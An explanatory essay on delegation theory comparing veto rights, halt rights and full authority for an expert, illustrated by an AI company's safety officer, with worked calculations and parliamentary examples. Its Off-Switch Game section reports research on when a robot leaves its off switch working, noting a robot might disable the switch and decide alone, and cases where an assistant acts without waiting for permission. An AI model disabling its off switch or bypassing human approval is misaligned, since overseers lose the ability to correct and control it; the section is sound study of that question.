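# Veto Rights as a Limited Form of Delegation to an Expert

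## What is the difference between letting an expert block and letting an expert choose?

In delegation theory, economists study how much freedom a decision-maker should give an expert who knows more than she does but does not want quite the same thing. She can hand over the whole decision, ask for advice and then decide for herself, or grant a veto, which is the power to stop a decision without the power to make a different one. However, economists use "veto" for several arrangements, and in some of them the person who knows less holds it.

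Suppose that an AI company appoints a safety officer. Management sets a release date for a new model, and the officer, who has studied the test results, can stop the release. She cannot order a release or choose a narrower one, such as to a hundred vetted customers. If management never proposes to release a model that she considers harmless, it stays unreleased. Real posts come close to this. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, leads a four-person panel at OpenAI that can halt the release of systems it finds unsafe, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Kolter describes a power a little wider than refusal, since the panel can request a delay until the company has put certain mitigations in place. A reviewer who can attach a condition to her refusal has some influence over the next proposal, which is separate from the power to refuse.

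### The basic model

The *principal* is the party whose interests the arrangement should serve and who decides how much authority to hand over. The *expert* is the better-informed party. In the safety officer's case, the principal might be the company's board, the expert is the officer, and management is a third party, the *proposer*.

The standard model, in the form that He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, give it, reduces the decision to a single number, *a*. The right number depends on circumstances, which the model also compresses into a number, θ, somewhere between 0 and 1. Only the expert observes θ. The payoffs are

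principal: −(*a* − θ)²  expert: −(*a* − θ − *b*)²

so the principal wants *a* to equal θ and loses the square of any miss, while the expert wants *a* to equal θ + *b*. The gap *b* is the expert's *bias*. Both want a higher decision when θ is higher, which is why the expert's knowledge is worth something to the principal at all. He and colleagues have in mind a headquarters and a local manager. The manager sees the state of the market and knows better how much to invest, but he would like to run a bigger business, so his favourite investment always lies somewhat above the one that headquarters would choose with the same facts.

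The same algebra applies to the safety officer if *a* measures how tightly the company restricts the model, from 0 for an open release to 1 for no release. If the board would want restrictions of 0.5 after seeing the test results, a cautious officer with a bias of 0.2 wants 0.7. She may have this bias because she expects more blame for an accident than credit for a useful product, and it doesn't make her dishonest or wrong.

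A constant bias is a modelling choice, and some experts are more biased than that. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2022) studies experts whose preferences do not depend on θ at all, such as a financial adviser who recommends whatever pays the highest commission.

The model also excludes payments tied to the decision. The board cannot give the officer a bonus for each release she lets through or charge her for each one she stops. It can pay her a fixed salary, because that is the same whatever she does. The assumption suits most of the institutions in this literature. For example, payments don't depend on how shareholders vote on a merger or whether creditors consent to new debt.

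### Why every rule without payments is a menu

A principal who cannot pay for good decisions can still limit which decisions are possible. The set of decisions the expert may choose from is the *menu*, which the papers call the "delegation set". It can range from a single decision, which leaves the expert no choice, to every possible decision, which is *unrestricted delegation*.

*Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) restates an observation by the economist Bengt Holmström that any procedure the board sets up is equivalent to letting the officer choose from a list of decisions. Suppose the officer writes a memo, a committee questions her and scores her answers, and the score determines how tightly the company restricts the model. Her conduct in this procedure leads to some final decision. Nobody else can see θ, so the procedure can respond only to what she does, and she has the same choices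 of how to act whether the model is safe or dangerous. She will therefore work out which of the reachable decisions she likes best and act to produce it, which gives the same result as if the board had listed those decisions and let her pick.

With payments, each item on the list would pair a decision with a sum of money, and the board could put a high price on extreme decisions. Without payments, the board controls only which decisions go on the list. The argument also needs the expert's information to be unverifiable. The equivalence fails if she holds test logs that she can show but cannot forge, because some actions are then open to her only when the facts support her case.

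In Mylovanov's leading example, the expert chooses from a menu of all decisions from 0 to 1 − *b*, where *b* is her bias. If her bias is 0.2, the menu stops at 0.8. She chooses her favourite decision, θ + 0.2, when θ is at most 0.6, and 0.8, the closest decision on the menu, when θ is higher.

Items on a menu can also be lotteries. Hu and Lei describe a political adviser who values an aggressive policy at 2, a mild one at 1 and the status quo at 0, whatever the facts. A policy-maker who offers her both policies outright learns nothing, since she always picks the aggressive one. If he instead promises to approve the mild policy for certain but the aggressive one only with probability one half, keeping the status quo otherwise, both items are worth 1 to her. She then has no reason to misreport, though no reason to be truthful either.

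That promise is hard to keep. Once an honest adviser has recommended the aggressive policy, the policy-maker knows that it suits the facts and would rather skip the coin toss. A menu works as written only if the principal stands by it afterwards, and Mylovanov sorts arrangements by how far she has committed herself. If she may respond to the expert with any decision she likes, the expert gives only *advice*, which the papers call "cheap talk". If she has given up the right to reverse the expert at all, the delegation is unrestricted. In the intermediate case, she can replace the expert's decision with exactly one other, the *default*, which is fixed beforehand and takes effect after a refusal.

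### Four arrangements that share a name

People use the word "veto" for at least four arrangements. They differ in who speaks first and who knows more, and therefore in which outcomes the expert can bring about.

| Arrangement | Who makes the proposal | The expert's menu |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification | The expert | Every proposal that the principal would accept, and the default |
| Halt right | Someone else | The proposal and the default |
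| Gatekeeping | Nobody yet | The status quo, and whatever the others would decide once the matter is open |
| Approval requirement | Someone else | The proposal and the default |

Under *ratification* the expert proposes and the principal accepts or refuses. The expert's unwritten menu consists of the proposals that the principal will accept after considering what she can infer from the expert's having made them. Suppose the officer has a bias of 0.2, θ is 0.5, and the default is no release, which is 1 on the scale. If the officer made the proposal, she could propose restrictions of 0.7. A board that knew her bias could infer that θ is 0.5, and it would accept because 0.7 is nearer to 0.5 than 1 is.

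Suppose instead that management makes the proposal and the officer has only a *right to block*. If management proposes light restrictions of 0.3, she can only accept that or block the release, which is 1. Her own favourite is 0.7, which is 0.4 away from the proposal and 0.3 away from no release, so she blocks. The board would have preferred 0.3 to no release. The officer's knowledge and aims are the same as before, but the model is shelved instead of released with moderate restrictions. She would have accepted a proposal of 0.5, so the outcome under a right to block depends a good deal on what management proposes.

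Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, study this second situation in a more general form, where the proposer may offer several options at once. For example, a search committee can send up three candidates, and a spending bill that sets a maximum lets a president who signs it spend any amount up to that maximum. The blocking party chooses from these options and the status quo, which the proposer cannot remove. Their model differs from the safety officer's case because the blocking party's private knowledge is of her own taste, and the proposer wants the same outcome whatever she knows. He gives her options to avoid a refusal, whereas a board appoints a safety officer because it wants her knowledge of the model to affect the decision.

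Unlike a veto, gatekeeping power is used before a proposal is made. *Gatekeeping* (Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel, 2005) defines it as the first mover's right to enforce the status quo alone, so that no proposal ever comes up. A safety officer with this power could keep a release off management's agenda, but she would have to decide before she knew whether management was going to propose 0.3 or 0.6, so she would be comparing the status quo with a forecast of the proposal. Crombez and colleagues rank gatekeeping below an ordinary veto. They looked for written rules that grant it in governments around the world and found them rare or nonexistent.

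The *approval requirement* gives the expert the same options as the halt right, and the two lead to different outcomes only when she does nothing.

### Two terms that mislead

In the economics papers, "veto-based delegation" means ratification, in which the expert proposes and the *less*-informed side holds the veto. Mylovanov uses the term this way, as do Hu and Lei, whose examples include the "closed rule" in the United States House of Representatives, under which members can only approve or reject a committee's bill. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, likewise asks whether a principal who delegates should keep a "veto-right". The safety officer's case is the reverse, because the person who has read the test results holds the veto. A finding in these papers that vetoes work badly, or Mylovanov's "veto-power principle" on how much a principal can achieve by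 holding a veto, therefore applies to boards that overrule their experts and does not automatically apply to experts who overrule management.

You can't tell from the legal form of a veto right whether its holder is the expert. A creditor who must consent before a company takes on more debt has the same formal power as a safety officer who must consent before a release. Mylovanov treats the creditor as the uninformed party because the company knows its own business better. If the creditor were the better judge of the risk, the same clause would give the veto to an expert, as in the safety officer's case.

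The term "full delegation" has three meanings in these papers. Mylovanov uses it to mean that the principal commits never to reverse the expert. He and his colleagues use it for a menu that runs from 0 to 1, the range of decisions the principal could want, so an expert whose favourite is 1.1 must choose 1. Kartik and colleagues use it to mean that the blocking party may choose anything between the status quo and the proposer's favourite. Only the first is unrestricted delegation. A reader who compares theorems about "full delegation" from different papers may therefore be comparing different menus.

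### What happens when the expert says nothing

Suppose the safety officer doesn't respond before a release because she is ill that week or gets the test results late. Under a *halt right*, the model is released anyway, because the project goes ahead unless she acts. Under an *approval requirement*, the project waits until she consents.

The British Parliament runs both systems side by side. Ministers make much of the country's detailed law themselves, in the form of statutory instruments, under powers that an Act of Parliament has given them. Parliament usually cannot amend an instrument. It can only let it stand or stop it. (Here, too, the less-informed side probably holds the veto. The example bears only on silence.)

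Under the affirmative procedure, an instrument has no effect, or no continuing effect, unless Parliament expressly approves it, according to Erskine May's *Parliamentary control and scrutiny*. Under the negative procedure, it becomes law without further action unless either House votes to annul it within a fixed period, usually 40 days according to UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*. The Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation* reports that about 75% of secondary legislation normally goes through the negative procedure and about 25% through the affirmative.

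Much of the practical difference between the negative and affirmative procedures is who has to find time for a debate. Any member of the House of Commons may table a motion to annul a negative instrument, but the government does not have to provide a debate, and motions from backbenchers rarely get one, so a crowded timetable helps the minister. Under the affirmative procedure, a draft has no deadline, as Erskine May's *Time limits* explains, but it cannot come into effect until both Houses have approved it (or the Commons alone, on financial matters), so a crowded timetable hurts the minister.

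Parliament refuses instruments too rarely to tell whether it does so more often when it has to vote. According to the Institute for Government, the Commons last annulled a negative instrument in 1979 and last failed to pass an affirmative one in 1978. The Lords last did so in 2000 and 2015, respectively.

For some instruments, the effect of Parliament's silence changes partway through. A minister who needs to act quickly can use the "made affirmative" procedure, under which the instrument takes effect at once but lapses unless Parliament approves it within a set time, usually 28 or 40 days. The government used this procedure to make its coronavirus lockdown regulations for England and Wales.

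The rarer "super-affirmative" procedure adds an earlier stage in which the minister shows Parliament a proposal and committees recommend changes. Parliament then approves or rejects the final draft. The minister may ignore the recommendations, but he knows that Parliament must still approve the result. Kolter's requests for delay until the company has made certain changes look more like this procedure than like a plain right to halt.

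## How close can a right to block come to the best delegation?

How much the principal loses by letting the expert choose only between a proposal and the default depends on the kind of decision. If the only question is whether to launch, and the expert is more cautious than the principal, a right to block can work exactly as well as handing over the whole decision. If the question is how far to go, a choice between two well-placed options achieves at least three quarters of what the best menu of options could. But when a safety officer can only halt a release, one of her two options is badly placed, because the alternative to the proposal is no release. In the standard model, her right to block then achieves only about half of what the best menu could, and it does more harm than good if she is very cautious.

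The benchmark for these comparisons comes from the literature on delegation. The numbers for two-option menus, halt rights and launch decisions are original calculations, shown with enough working for readers to check them.

### The best menu for a cautious expert

From here on, the decision measures how widely the company releases its model, from 0 for no release to 1 for an open release. This reverses the earlier scale, so a cautious officer with a bias of *b* now wants θ − *b* where the board wants θ. All values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the board's loss is the square of the difference between the decision and θ.

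A board with no expert does best to choose 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the board lets the officer take any decision, she always picks θ − *b*, which misses by *b*, so the loss is *b*². Unrestricted delegation therefore beats having no expert when *b* is below about 0.29.

The board can improve on this by ruling out the officer's most cautious decisions. Suppose it sets a floor *f*. She chooses *f* whenever she would prefer something lower, which happens when θ is less than *f* + *b*. The average θ in those cases is (*f* + *b*)/2, which is what the board would choose if it knew only that θ was in that range. The best floor equals this average, so *f* = (*f* + *b*)/2, which gives *f* = *b*. An officer with a bias of 0.1 may then choose anything from 0.1 upwards.

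When θ is above 2*b*, she chooses θ − *b*, and the board loses *b*². When θ is below 2*b*, she takes the floor, which is too high as often as it is too low. The average loss is

*b*²(1 − 2*b*) + 2*b*³/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) reports that Holmström proved that no other menu does better under these assumptions. This menu is therefore the *best delegation*, meaning that the board cannot get more out of the officer's knowledge without payments. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) cites later proofs that adding lotteries to the menu would not help either. The officer never wants a decision above 1 − *b*, so in practice she chooses from the range *b* to 1 − *b*. That range shrinks as her bias grows. At a bias of 0.5, it contains only the decision 0.5, which the board could have taken without her.

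The board should allow every decision above the floor, even though the officer is too cautious there as well. Mylovanov explains why for the mirror-image case of an expert who wants to go too far. If the principal removes decisions from the middle of the menu, the expert moves to one edge of the gap or the other. Her misses have the same average but vary more, and with squared losses the variation hurts both sides. In this model, a gap of width *w* inside the range adds *w*³/12 to the board's loss. A small gap therefore does little harm, but doubling the width multiplies the added loss by eight, and a right to block leaves one very wide gap in the menu.

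The uniform distribution, squared losses and constant bias are special assumptions. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, studied the problem more generally and found that an unbroken range is the best menu when the two sides' preferences are closely enough aligned.

### Two options instead of a range

Now let the board offer only two decisions, *x* and a larger one *y*. The officer takes *y* when her favourite is nearer to *y* than to *x*, which means when θ is above (*x* + *y*)/2 + *b*. If *s* stands for the sum *x* + *y* and *d* for the difference *y* − *x*, the board's average loss comes to

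1/3 + *d*(*b*² − *s*²/4) + (*s* + *d*)²/4 − (*s* + *d*)/2.

Setting both derivatives to zero gives *s* = 1 and *d* = 1/2 − 2*b*². The best pair is therefore

*x* = 1/4 + *b*²,  *y* = 3/4 − *b*²,  with a loss of 1/48 + *b*²/2 − *b*⁴.

An unbiased officer gets the options 0.25 and 0.75, the midpoints of the lower and upper halves of the scale. Her choice gives one bit of information and cuts the loss by three quarters, from 1/12 to 1/48. Further options add much less. If she chooses among *n* evenly spaced options, the remaining loss is 1/*n*² of the original, so a third option raises the reduction only from 75% to 89%.

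The table compares the arrangements at several levels of bias. The "share" columns give each arrangement's reduction in loss as a percentage of the reduction under the best delegation. Both reductions are measured from the loss with no expert, which is 0.0833. For the best pair, the share simplifies to ¾(1 + 2*b*)²/(1 + 4*b*).

| Bias | Unrestricted: loss | Best delegation: loss | Best two options: loss | Share | No release as default: loss | Share |
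|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0208 | 75% | 0.0370 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0257 | 77% | 0.0437 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0.0392 | 82% | 0.0629 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 | 0.0482 | 84% | 0.0768 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 | 0.0752 | 93% | 0.1318 | worse than no expert |

The best pair's share of the gain rises with the officer's bias and approaches 100% as *b* nears 0.5, but the gain itself is small when the bias is large. At a bias of 0.4, even the best menu lowers the board's loss only from 0.0833 to 0.0747, and the best pair secures 93% of that reduction. It comes this close because the best menu is narrow. The menu runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so offering only the best pair, 0.41 and 0.59, gives up little.

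The comparison with unrestricted delegation matters more in practice, since a board may find it easier to hand over a decision entirely than to write a menu with the right floor. Giving the officer two well-chosen options does better than unrestricted delegation once her bias exceeds about 0.197. Below that, the board gains more from letting her pick the right degree than from protecting itself against her caution.

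### When the alternative is no release at all

The best pair at a bias of 0.1 is 0.26 and 0.74. If the officer blocked the wider release under such a scheme, the company would still make a narrow one. An ordinary halt right doesn't work like that. The default is 0, and the board (or a management that acts for it) can choose only the proposal. With the lower option fixed at 0, the loss becomes

1/3 − *y*³/4 + *y*² − (1 − *b*²)*y*,

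and the best proposal is *y* = ⅔(2 − √(1 + 3*b*²)). At a bias of 0.1 that is about 0.657. The loss is about 0.044, which is 53% of the gain from the best delegation.

The officer blocks this proposal whenever θ is below 0.428, but a board that knew θ would block it only when θ was below 0.328. In the tenth of cases between these figures, she shelves a model that the board would rather have released as proposed.

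These disagreements account for only a small part of the loss. Even if the officer shares the board's aims exactly, the board loses 0.037 if she can only halt. It would lose the same amount by giving unrestricted authority to an officer with a bias of 0.19.

Most of the loss comes from limiting the choice to these two options. At a bias of 0.1, the loss is 0.009 with the best menu and 0.026 with the best pair. Moving the lower option in that pair from 0.26 to 0 raises the loss to 0.044. So about half of the shortfall comes from having only two options, and the other half comes from having "no release" as one of them.

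A halt right lets the officer choose 0 and takes away the moderate decisions that would have kept her from choosing it. Together these do much more damage than allowing 0 does alone. The best menu leaves out every decision below 0.1. If the board instead let her choose anything from 0 up, its loss would rise only from 0.0087 to 0.0093, because she would choose 0 only when θ was below 0.1. Under a halt right she chooses 0 in 43% of cases, because the narrow releases she would have preferred aren't available.

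More bias makes this worse. Once the bias exceeds about 0.27, the board is better off with no officer and a release of 0.5 every time. Below that level, the board would do better to let the officer decide everything. So in this model, a halt right with "no release" as the default is never the best of the three, whatever the level of bias.

This strong conclusion depends on the assumption that every θ is equally likely. Under that assumption, "no release" is almost never the right answer, so any arrangement with that default is at a disadvantage. The calculation also takes the default as given, although a principal who can choose it may do much better, and it gives the officer only one proposal. On the other hand, it assumes that whoever makes the proposal wants what the board wants and knows the officer's bias, which makes the halt right look better.

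### When two options are enough

Suppose that a new model is either harmless, so that θ is 1, or dangerous, so that θ is 0. Management proposes an open release. If the model is dangerous, the officer blocks it. If it is harmless, she would prefer a release of 1 − *b*, but she lets the proposal through as long as her bias *b* is below 0.5, because 1 − *b* is then closer to 1 than to 0. The board gets exactly what it wants in both cases, so a halt right is better than unrestricted delegation, under which she would release a harmless model a little too narrowly.

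The result depends on there being only two states. If a third kind of model calls for a release of 0.5, a menu of 0, 0.5 and 1 still gives perfect results with an officer whose bias is 0.1, but a halt right doesn't. The best single proposal is 0.75, which she accepts for the harmless and intermediate models. If the three kinds are equally likely, the halt right cuts the board's loss from 0.167 with no officer to 0.042, which is three quarters of the reduction the menu achieves.

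Anesi and Seidmann worked out the best menu for any finite number of evenly spaced, equally likely states. They found that, unless the expert is so biased that the menu shrinks to one decision, the principal should leave out some decisions in the middle of the range as well as some at one end. Their example is a jury. Many people believe that jurors are too eager to reach a verdict and will convict on a lesser charge when the evidence on the serious one is unclear. A judge therefore tells them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. Jurors who think he may have committed murder but certainly did not commit manslaughter can't settle on manslaughter, so they acquit.

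Two options can also be best when θ varies continuously, if the expert's bias changes enough with the facts. Ball and Gao credit this result to Melumad and Shibano, who in 1991 extended Holmström's model to a bias that varies with θ. Suppose an officer always wants something close to a medium-sized release, whatever the tests show. Her favourite is 0.4 + 0.2θ, which ranges only from 0.4 to 0.6 as θ goes from 0 to 1. She therefore wants too large a release for the worst models and too small a release for the best. If she chooses freely, the board's average loss is 0.053. If the board makes her choose between 0.25 and 0.75, she picks 0.75 exactly when θ is above 0.5, and the loss drops to 0.021. No other menu gives the board a smaller loss, because any moderate option would let her avoid revealing which half of the scale θ is in.

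However, the gain depends on which options the officer has. If she must choose between a proposal and no release, the best proposal is about 0.97, and it brings only about 6% of the gain from letting her choose between 0.25 and 0.75. Even the smallest releases she favours are so far from 0 that she will accept any proposal up to 0.8, whatever the evidence. The board therefore learns nothing from her response unless it proposes something close to a full release.

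So far the officer has known θ from the start. A real reviewer has to read the test results first, and may not bother if they make little difference to what she can do. Ball and Gao study an expert who chooses how much effort to put into learning the state. They find that when the bias is small, the best menu has a gap around the decision the expert would take if she learned nothing. Removing that decision makes her worse off if she stays uninformed, which gives her a reason to learn.

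A halt right has a wide gap like this. An officer with a bias of 0.1 who knows nothing about the model would prefer a release of 0.4. The best menu for an informed officer allows this, and learning θ would lower her average loss by about 0.081. Under a halt right with a proposal of 0.657, she can't choose 0.4, and learning θ would lower her loss by about 0.121, or 50% more. If the effort of reading the tests is equivalent to a loss of 0.1 for her, she will read them under the halt right but not under the menu. The board's loss is then 0.044 with the halt right and 0.093 with the menu, which is worse than having no officer.

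The ranking in the table holds only for an expert who is already informed or would become informed anyway. A halt right still may not be the best way to make reviewers work, because a board could design a menu with a better-placed gap.

### A yes-or-no decision

Many decisions have only two useful options. For example, a company may have to either launch a product on a certain day or drop it. Suppose a launch is worth 1 to the board, minus 20 if there is an accident. If the probability of an accident is *q*, the expected value of launching is 1 − 20*q*, so the board wants to launch when *q* is below 0.05. The board knows only that *q* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.08.

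The safety officer knows *q*. She puts the cost of an accident at 25 rather than 20, so she would launch only when *q* is below 0.04. She has the right to halt a launch, and management always proposes one.

With no officer, the board launches every time and gets 1 − 20 × 0.04 = 0.20 on average. If an officer lets through only launches with *q* below a cut-off *c*, the board gets (*c* − 10*c*²)/0.08 on average.

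| The officer blocks when *q* is above | Board's average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1125 |
| 0.02 | 0.2000 |
| 0.03 | 0.2625 |
| 0.04 | 0.3000 |
| 0.05 (the board's own cut-off) | 0.3125 |
| 0.06 | 0.3000 |
| 0.08 (she never blocks) | 0.2000 |

The cautious officer brings the board from 0.20 to 0.30, which is 89% of the way to the 0.3125 it would get if it knew *q* itself. Her moderate bias does little harm here because she makes the wrong decision only when *q* is between 0.04 and 0.05, where the launch is worth little to the board.

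An officer stricter than 0.02 does net damage, because the good launches she stops would have done more good than the bad ones would have done harm. An officer who is too lax never does net damage. She may let through launches she ought to stop, but those would have gone ahead without her, and the board would also have stopped every launch she does stop.

The board would gain nothing by also giving the officer the power to order a launch. Whether she has full authority or only a halt right, the launch goes ahead when *q* is below 0.04 and she stops it otherwise.

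This equivalence holds because the launches the cautious officer favours are *nested* inside those the board favours, meaning that the board would launch whatever she would. The board can therefore safely propose every launch, even if it expects most launches to be bad. Suppose *q* could be as high as 0.16. A launch would then be worth −0.6 on average, and a board with no officer would never launch. With the same officer in place, the board can propose every time and gets 0.15.

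In that second case, the officer can't do net harm however cautious she is, because she can't leave the board worse off than if it never launched. So whether a strict officer does harm depends on both how strict she is and what the company would have done without her.

Some bias may even help the board if the officer has to work to find out *q*. When *q* is at most 0.08, an unbiased officer, who shares the board's view of accidents, would allow the launch without studying the tests and expect 0.20. Studying them would raise this to 0.3125, a gain of 0.1125. Without studying, the cautious officer expects 1 − 25 × 0.04 = 0 from allowing the launch, the same as from blocking it. Learning *q* would raise this to 0.25. If the effort lowers either officer's payoff by 0.15, only the cautious officer studies the tests, and the board expects 0.30 from her and 0.20 from the unbiased officer.

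Ball and Gao prove something similar for decisions of degree. For a range of costs of learning, the principal prefers an expert with a small bias to one with none. Their explanation is different. A biased expert who has not learned anything favours a different decision from the one the principal would favour, so the principal loses less by ruling that decision out.

### The same sum in the Off-Switch Game

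An unbiased officer who knows *q* raises the board's payoff from 0.20 to 0.3125, so her right to block is worth 0.1125. For any project, let *U* be what it is worth to the principal. The value of a block in the hands of someone who knows *U* and shares the principal's aims is

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for an average over everything that might be true. The first term is the payoff when she stops every bad project. The second is the best that the principal could do without her, by always going ahead or never doing so.

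In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) arrived at the same quantity while studying a different problem, which was when a robot would leave its off switch working. In their game, the robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce its intended action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

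The robot is in the board's position. Its only goal is to do what is good for the human, but only the human knows how good the action would be. The formula gives the robot's incentive to wait, which is never negative if the human stops the action exactly when *U* is negative. The incentive is positive if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Being switched off by such a human is evidence that the action would have been a mistake, which the robot wants to avoid.

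The result holds only if the robot values only the human's payoff, the human knows *U* and acts on it, and waiting does not reduce the payoff. It also requires that the game be played only once and that the human's choice be the robot's only source of further information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

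They also relax the assumption that the human never errs. If π(*U*) is the probability that she lets an action worth *U* go ahead, the value of waiting becomes

E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

and this can be negative. Their example is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car is nearly certain of what it ought to do, and the toddler would press a big red button for no good reason, so the car should not offer one.

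When the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the value of waiting splits into two parts:

σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow an action as it gets better, and *C* is the event that she reverses what the robot would have done on its own. The first part is the benefit of her reversals not being random, and it is larger when the robot is more uncertain. The second part is the loss the reversals would cause if they were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

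The formula with π also applies to the safety officer. Her bias is a difference in aims, not a mistake, but it affects the board's payoff in the same way, through π, which is 1 when *q* is below 0.04 and 0 otherwise. Her block is worth 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. An unbiased officer who makes mistakes can do worse. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whatever the stakes, the board gets 0.3125 − 0.425*e*, so it would do better without her once she is wrong more than about 26% of the time. For a yes-or-no decision, a careful reviewer with somewhat different priorities can therefore be worth more than a careless one who shares the board's priorities.

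### Where blocking and deciding come apart

The equivalence between a right to block and full authority can fail if the board doesn't know the officer's bias. Suppose again that *q* may be as high as 0.16, and that the officer is equally likely to be the cautious one, with a cut-off of 0.04, or an enthusiast for the product who approves anything below 0.14. The cautious officer would give the board 0.15 on average and the enthusiast −0.35. A board that can't tell them apart would expect −0.10 from proposing a launch, so it proposes nothing and gets 0. If it had given the officer full authority, it would have expected −0.10. A right to block is therefore safer than full delegation here, but the board doesn't benefit from the cautious officer's knowledge.

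Private information on both sides causes trouble even when nobody is biased. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, changed the game so that the human and the AI assistant each see only part of the facts. In one of their examples, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the payoffs from running the code:

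| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user has to decide without knowing which code she is approving. Her best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the user follows the same rule and the average rises to 1.75. Her right to block everything therefore lowers their average payoff by 0.75, even though they want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

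The trouble arises because the human and the assistant each know something the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues prove that if the human's observations already include everything useful in the assistant's, the assistant can always wait for her without loss. If the assistant's observations include everything useful in hers, it never needs to wait. The trouble also goes away if either can pass on everything they have seen, because the other can then decide alone. The launch example meets the condition for a right to block, since the officer knows *q* and the board knows nothing that she doesn't. A real management may know things about its customers or competitors that would change her answer. If it can't convey them, she is in the same position as the user who approves code without knowing which kind it is.

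Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues give cases in which a better-informed human makes it optimal for the assistant to wait less often. The human can therefore end up reviewing fewer decisions, although the pair's expected payoff never falls when either of them learns more.

When the two sides differ in their aims as well as their information, a mutual veto has another weakness. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, model a principal and an expert who each receive a noisy signal about whether a project is good, where the expert leans towards accepting. One arrangement requires both to agree. In another, the principal decides alone when her own signal is very good or very bad, and hands the decision to the expert when it is inconclusive. She does better with the second. An expert who has sole responsibility for a doubtful case is careful about accepting.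 If the principal can still refuse, he can afford to be less careful, because his acceptance only matters when her signal was also good enough for her to agree. (Whether she could do as well by just asking his opinion is a separate question.)

The remaining condition in the launch example was that management always proposes. If it proposes nothing, the officer can't launch a safe product herself, and the board gets 0 instead of 0.30. Selective proposals can be nearly as bad. Suppose management profits more from riskier products and proposes only those with *q* above 0.03. The officer judges as well as before, but she can now let through only the launches between 0.03 and 0.04, and the board's average payoff is 0.0375.

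## What if the expert proposes and the principal holds the veto?

Under ratification, the expert makes a proposal, and the less-informed principal can only accept it or refuse it and get the default. Whether this helps the principal depends on what the veto is compared with and who chooses the default. A legislature can gain by giving up the right to amend a committee's bill and keeping only the right to refuse it. In a similar model, the principal usually does better by giving up the right to refuse as well, but a veto with the right default does as well as the best delegation.

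### Why a legislature would give up amendments

The US Constitution lets each chamber of Congress make its own rules, so a majority of the House of Representatives could insist on the right to amend every bill. But the House has often agreed to procedures that prohibit amendments. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel 1987) traces this practice to the late nineteenth century. By the end of the 1870s, the House was passing major bills by motions that allowed neither amendments nor debate. These motions needed the votes of two thirds of the members present, so the members were restricting themselves.

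Gilligan and Krehbiel explain this with a model in which a committee and its parent body start out equally unsure what a policy would do. The committee can spend resources to find out exactly. The parent body sees whether the committee has done so, but not what it has learned. The committee then proposes a bill. Under an *open rule*, the parent body can pass anything it likes, while under a *closed rule* it can only accept or reject the bill as written.

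Suppose the committee always wants to spend $100 million more on a programme than the House would want with the same facts. Under an open rule, if the committee asked for exactly what it wanted, the House would cut every request by $100 million. The committee would then pad its requests, the House would cut them further, and soon the House could learn little from them about what the programme needs. Gilligan and Krehbiel find that the House then often decides under substantial uncertainty. The committee also gains so little influence by learning the facts that it often doesn't learn them.

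Under a closed rule, the House can reject a bill but not amend it, and the status quo may be worse for the House than a programme that costs slightly more than it would like. The committee can therefore ask for something closer to what it wants, the House can infer more from the request, and the committee has more reason to study the subject. Bills lean towards the committee's preferences, but the House still gains on balance as long as the two sides' preferences are not extremely far apart and expertise is not prohibitively expensive.

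This is an argument for giving up amendments. It doesn't show that the House should keep the veto, because it leaves out the option of letting the committee decide alone.

### What keeping the veto costs

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein finds that a principal who delegates usually does worse by keeping a veto unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

Suppose the expert heads a product team at the AI company. He has seen the test results and wants a wider release than the board would. When the board would want θ, he wants θ + *b*. (Decisions above 1 stand for promoting the product harder than an ordinary open release would.) Suppose also that his bias *b* is 0.1 and that if the board refuses his proposal, nothing is released, so the default is 0.

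If the product head always proposed his favourite, the board could subtract 0.1 to find θ. It would then refuse any proposal below 0.2, because θ would be below 0.1 and so closer to 0 than to the proposal. Knowing this, he would propose 0.2 even when θ was only 0.05, so the board could no longer infer from a proposal of 0.2 that θ was 0.1.

The two sides can reach an *equilibrium*, where neither could do better by acting differently, given what the other does and what the board infers. In one equilibrium, the product head proposes 0.1 when θ is below 0.1, proposes 0.3 when θ is between 0.1 and 0.2, and asks for his favourite when θ is higher. The board is just willing to accept the two lowest proposals. For example, when he proposes 0.3, the board infers that θ is 0.15 on average, which is as close to 0.3 as to 0.

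The board never uses its veto in this equilibrium, but having it still does harm. The product head can't get a release between 0.1 and 0.3, even when both sides would prefer one to the outcome they get. This gap raises the board's average loss from 0.0100 under unrestricted delegation to 0.0107.

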